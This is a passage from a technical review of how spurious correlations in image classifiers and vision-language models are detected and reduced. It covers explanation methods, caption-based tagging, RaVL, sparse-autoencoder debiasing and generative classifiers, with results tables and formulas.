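Earlier research on explanations had found that invisible shortcuts are hard to detect. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class. In the normal networks used for comparison, it changed less than 10%.

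They then tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps of important pixels, scores for how much a prediction depends on a chosen concept, and lists of the most influential training images. When they knew what the signal was, heat maps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When they examined only images without the signal, as someone unaware of it would, none of the methods reliably distinguished the networks that relied on it from the normal ones.

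Heat maps also sometimes indicated that a network relied on a signal when it did not, so a highlighted hospital tag is weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Concept scores helped participants detect the shortcut, but only when they had been warned about possible spurious signals and the signal was visible. None of the other explanations helped, even with a warning.

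Editing tests can also miss a classifier's reliance on blur. PEEL keeps an edit only if it moves the classifier's logit margin more than a slight blur does. If the classifier relied on blur, the slight blur would move the margin too. Other edits would then find it harder to pass the test, and the test would not identify blur as a shortcut.

### Words missing from the vocabulary

A visible shortcut can still go unnamed if the tagger has no word for it. Sarridis and colleagues tested this in *MAVias* by training on Waterbirds with only part of the tagger's vocabulary. The last column is a separate calculation of the probability that a random selection of that size would keep at least one of five words for the same background.

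| Share of the vocabulary | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Chance of keeping one of five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.1% | 87.1% | 41% |
| 20% | 79.4% | 89.0% | 67% |
| 30% | 91.1% | 92.0% | 83% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 92% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 93.2% | 97% |
| 100% | 93.7% | 94.5% | 100% |

The rows for 40% and 50% must contain an error, because worst-group accuracy can't be higher than the average. The jump between 20% and 30% suggests that a few important words came back.

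If $k$ words in the vocabulary name a shortcut and the selection keeps a random share $f$ of the vocabulary, the probability of keeping at least one of those words is $1-(1-f)^k$. With 30% of the vocabulary, this is 83% for five words but only 30% for one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 30% of the vocabulary would be enough for a shortcut with a single name.

Even with 10% of the vocabulary, worst-group accuracy was higher than most papers report for ordinary training. Some useful words may have remained by chance. The loss that keeps the main network's scores small may also have helped, because it could reduce reliance on shortcuts that have no tag.

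### Medical and satellite images

Medical images have well-documented shortcuts that a general captioner is unlikely to mention. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Badgeley and others in which a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. Kim and colleagues found that ClipCap's captions were useless for X-rays and satellite images. LADDER did better on chest X-rays, identifying chest tubes as a shortcut, but it took its sentences from medical reports.

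*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) compares several debiasing methods on such images, from ISIC (photographs of skin lesions), COVID-19 (chest images) and FMOW (satellite images in 62 classes). The tests on the two medical datasets used BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and texts. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

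| Method | ISIC | COVID-19 | FMOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 42.2% | 44.8% | 18.1% |
| RoboShot | 53.3% | 32.8% | 10.9% |
| Ideal words | 41.4% | 23.5% | 11.1% |
| Calibrated projection | 21.4% | 44.8% | 19.5% |
| TIE\*, inferred attributes | 61.1% | 50.2% | 19.8% |

RoboShot, which prompts a language model to name the spurious features, raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points on the skin lesions but lowered it by 12 points on the chest images and 7 on the satellite images. Its average accuracy was lower than that of zero-shot classification on all three datasets. It had improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds with this paper's CLIP models, so good results on faces and birds don't reliably predict its performance in a specialized field.

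The results don't show how often the language model named the wrong feature. A correct name can also fail if its text embedding doesn't match what the feature looks like in an X-ray. Calibrated projection, which starts from a given description of the spurious feature, halved worst-group accuracy on the skin lesions but raised average accuracy from 70.2% to 72.5%.

### When a wrong name still helps

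A wrong word in a caption can still pick out the right images, as "Christmas tree" did for CelebA portraits with similar background colours. The word is more helpful when the captioner uses it much more often for images with the real feature than for images without it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 portraits have a red background, and the captioner mentions a Christmas tree in 30 of those 100 and in 18 of the other 900. Of the 48 portraits whose captions mention a tree, 62.5% have a red background. If a method gives those 48 portraits half of the total training weight, the red backgrounds' share of the weight rises from 10% to about 35%. The method has partly balanced the background colour, even though no one knew that colour was involved.

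This works only if the word serves as a marker for a set of images. LBC uses words this way, relying only on which captions contain a word and how accurate the classifier is on those images. When Zheng and colleagues dropped the accuracy information, replacing their spuriousness scores with a record of which words each caption contained, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell. MAVias might also work with a wrong name, because its tag branch can learn to connect the embedding of "Christmas tree" with whichever class the tag predicts, regardless of what the tag means.

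A wrong name is much less useful when another model acts on its meaning. If the background colour is misnamed "Christmas tree", CLIP would score the portraits for the presence of a tree, and an image editor would add or remove one. Projecting "Christmas tree" out of an embedding could leave the background colour almost untouched. Someone testing reliance with such edits might then conclude that the classifier uses neither trees nor anything related to them.

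Filtering by relevance can fail as well. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a captioner that describes a lemon on a tree as a yellow bird. In a dataset of birds, a language model could easily accept "yellow bird" as part of the class, so the method would not treat the lemon as a possible shortcut.

Misleading words are also hard for people to spot in a list. The ten words with the highest spuriousness scores for blond hair include "blow dryer", "scarf", "apple" and "animal". Some of the portraits might contain a blow dryer, or the word might stand for an object of a similar shape.

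### Describers with shortcuts of their own

The models that describe images can themselves rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 124 examples of this from existing tests in which a model answers multiple-choice questions about photographs. In one type of example, the model wrongly answers that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. In another, it wrongly answers that a person near a lake is wet.

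Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. For each of the 194, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. Yang and colleagues kept a question if any of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate on the pictures without the feature.

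They then tested 15 vision-language models on the 124 original photographs. The best two scored 37.9%, compared with 40.7% for guessing. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is unsurprising because the questions came from its own mistakes, but the other models' low scores suggest that different models make many of the same mistakes. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the 15 models scored between 64% and 85%.

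All 15 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the scores may not apply to current models. With only 124 questions, the standard error is about four points, and the best scores aren't clearly below chance. The generated pictures were easier, with the best model scoring 51.5%.

Methods that caption a classifier's errors are especially vulnerable to mistakes that the captioner and classifier share. If both mistake hikers with poles for skiers, the keyword will be "skiing" when it should refer to the poles. Such errors also violate the assumption, used in the analysis of captioner mistakes, that a captioner is equally reliable on all the images.

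Yang and colleagues tried to correct the models with instructions. Asking GPT-4o to first describe possible spurious features and then ignore them when answering raised its score from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking it to think step by step raised the score only to 25.0%.

Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two models on the generated pictures for some of the 124 patterns and tested them on photographs for the rest. "Mixed" training also included ordinary questions.

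| Model | Training | Photographs with a misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | none | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | mixed | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | misleading pictures only | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | none | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | mixed | 71.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | misleading pictures only | 80.0% | 56.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts, and that their accuracy on ordinary questions had partly depended on those shortcuts. The results could also be explained if the models had only learned to avoid the most obvious answer. A model could improve this way because the most tempting answer in the training pictures is usually wrong, but it would then do worse on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

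### Starting from image regions

One way to avoid these problems is to look for the shortcut in the images first, then have a person name it. *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) divides labelled validation images into regions, embeds each region with the vision-language model under test, and clusters the embeddings. One cluster might contain flowers and another butterflies.

RaVL then looks at the images that the model gets wrong. For each one, it finds the region that best matches the incorrect answer. It discards a cluster if fewer than a quarter of the relevant errors have their best-matching region in it. It ranks the remaining clusters by

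$$G_c=\sum_y w_y\,\big|p_{\text{in}}^y-p_{\text{out}}^y\big|,\qquad w_y=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}}^y,\,n_{\text{out}}^y)}{n_{\text{in}}^y+n_{\text{out}}^y}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}^y$ is the accuracy on images of class $y$ that contain a region from the cluster, $p_{\text{out}}^y$ is the accuracy on those that don't, and the $n$ values are the numbers of images. The weight makes a gap count for less if it depends on a few images. A 40-point gap contributes 0.4 to the score if half of the images contain the feature, but only 0.04 if 5% do.

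Varma and colleagues tested RaVL in 654 settings where they had introduced a spurious correlation. On average, 61.8% of the top ten regions in the highest-ranked cluster contained the spurious feature. They describe this as a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, but that baseline was a random ordering, which scored 21.2%. The comparison is more meaningful in the settings with the strongest shortcuts, where RaVL scored 91.1% and the best competing method 42.0%. All the methods were given the true outlines of the objects, so the results may be worse when an algorithm has to divide the images into regions.

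The RaVL paper also applies its method to existing models, without planting a shortcut. A CLIP model recognized 79.4% of fast food restaurants in images with shop signs and 31.2% in those without. Among chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, recognized the condition in 35.3% of those showing metal clips from the patient's clothing and 20.0% of those without. A general captioner would be unlikely to mention the clips. These comparisons don't prove that the signs and clips caused the differences, though, because images with them may differ in other ways. Editing the clips out of the X-rays would be a better test.

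To reduce the model's reliance on a cluster of regions, RaVL adds a loss that moves those regions' embeddings away from the classes they correlate with and moves other regions' embeddings closer to the correct class. In the settings where RaVL had found the shortcut most accurately, worst-group accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 31.0% for standard training and 37.7% for the best alternative. The reported 8.2% improvement over that alternative is relative, equal to 3.1 percentage points.

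RaVL can't isolate a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as JPEG compression. Like B2T, it needs validation images on which the shortcut fails.

### Starting from the model's internal features

A sparse autoencoder can look for properties that have no particular location. It converts an embedding $e$ into a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list:

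$$z=\text{act}(W_{\text{enc}}\,e+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number measures how strongly one learned feature is present, and training encourages each feature to represent a single concept. Yalavarthi and colleagues use these features in two methods. DIAL finds the features that match a description of the spurious attribute, whereas DIAL+ needs no description.

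DIAL+ sets each feature to zero in turn and records whether CLIP's predicted class changes. It then selects images that seem unusual for their predicted class, either because they lie far from its average embedding or because their nearest neighbours suggest another class. The features that most often change the predictions on these images count as spurious. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions of those features, the corrected embedding is

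$$e_{\text{clean}}=\hat e-\lambda\,QQ^\top\hat e$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much of these directions to remove. Both methods correct only the images that seem unusual. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset and model | Zero-shot | DIAL, with a description | DIAL+, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
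| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 52.8% | 42.3% |
| ISIC | 42.2% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| COVID-19 | 44.8% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| FMOW | 18.1% | 19.9% | 19.2% |

On the skin lesions, DIAL+ did better than all the methods in the previous table without needing the name of the artefact. TIE with true attribute labels scored slightly higher, at 65.9%. The gain on the chest images may mean little, because the two scores are consistent with a worst group of 29 images, where they would differ by one image, or 58, where they would differ by two.

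On Waterbirds with the smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, DIAL+ hardly changed the result, while a text description of the backgrounds added more than ten points. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds are too varied to capture easily. A text description can therefore still help when a shortcut is spread over many internal features.

The autoencoder can also represent only a limited number of features. For ViT-L/14, whose embeddings contain 768 numbers, it has 6,144 features, an expansion factor of eight. Yalavarthi and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on biomedical images for the medical datasets. They chose the settings for each dataset with an automatic search that used no labels, but the search ranges differed between datasets, so the method may need some adjustment for a new one.

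DIAL+ also has the identification problem, because it has no information about which features define the class. It treats features that change the predictions on unusual images as spurious, but a core feature could also change them, for example if a waterbird with an unusual beak is far from the average waterbird.

### Modelling the whole image

A generative classifier avoids both names and a search for suspicious features. It learns what images of each class look like and chooses the class that makes a new image most probable, after allowing for how common each class is:

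$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

An ordinary classifier can lower its loss using only the background and may then learn little about the bird. A generative classifier also has to model the bird, because the bird is part of the image.

Even a perfect generative classifier uses the background as evidence. In the Waterbirds training set, 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds are on land. If bird and background are independent within each class, the classifier would recognize a waterbird on land only if the bird's appearance were more than 62 times as probable for a waterbird as for a landbird. A clear photograph of a duck might pass that threshold, but a distant or partly hidden duck might not. The classifier would also use a difference in JPEG compression between the classes as evidence if its model of the images were detailed enough to include it.
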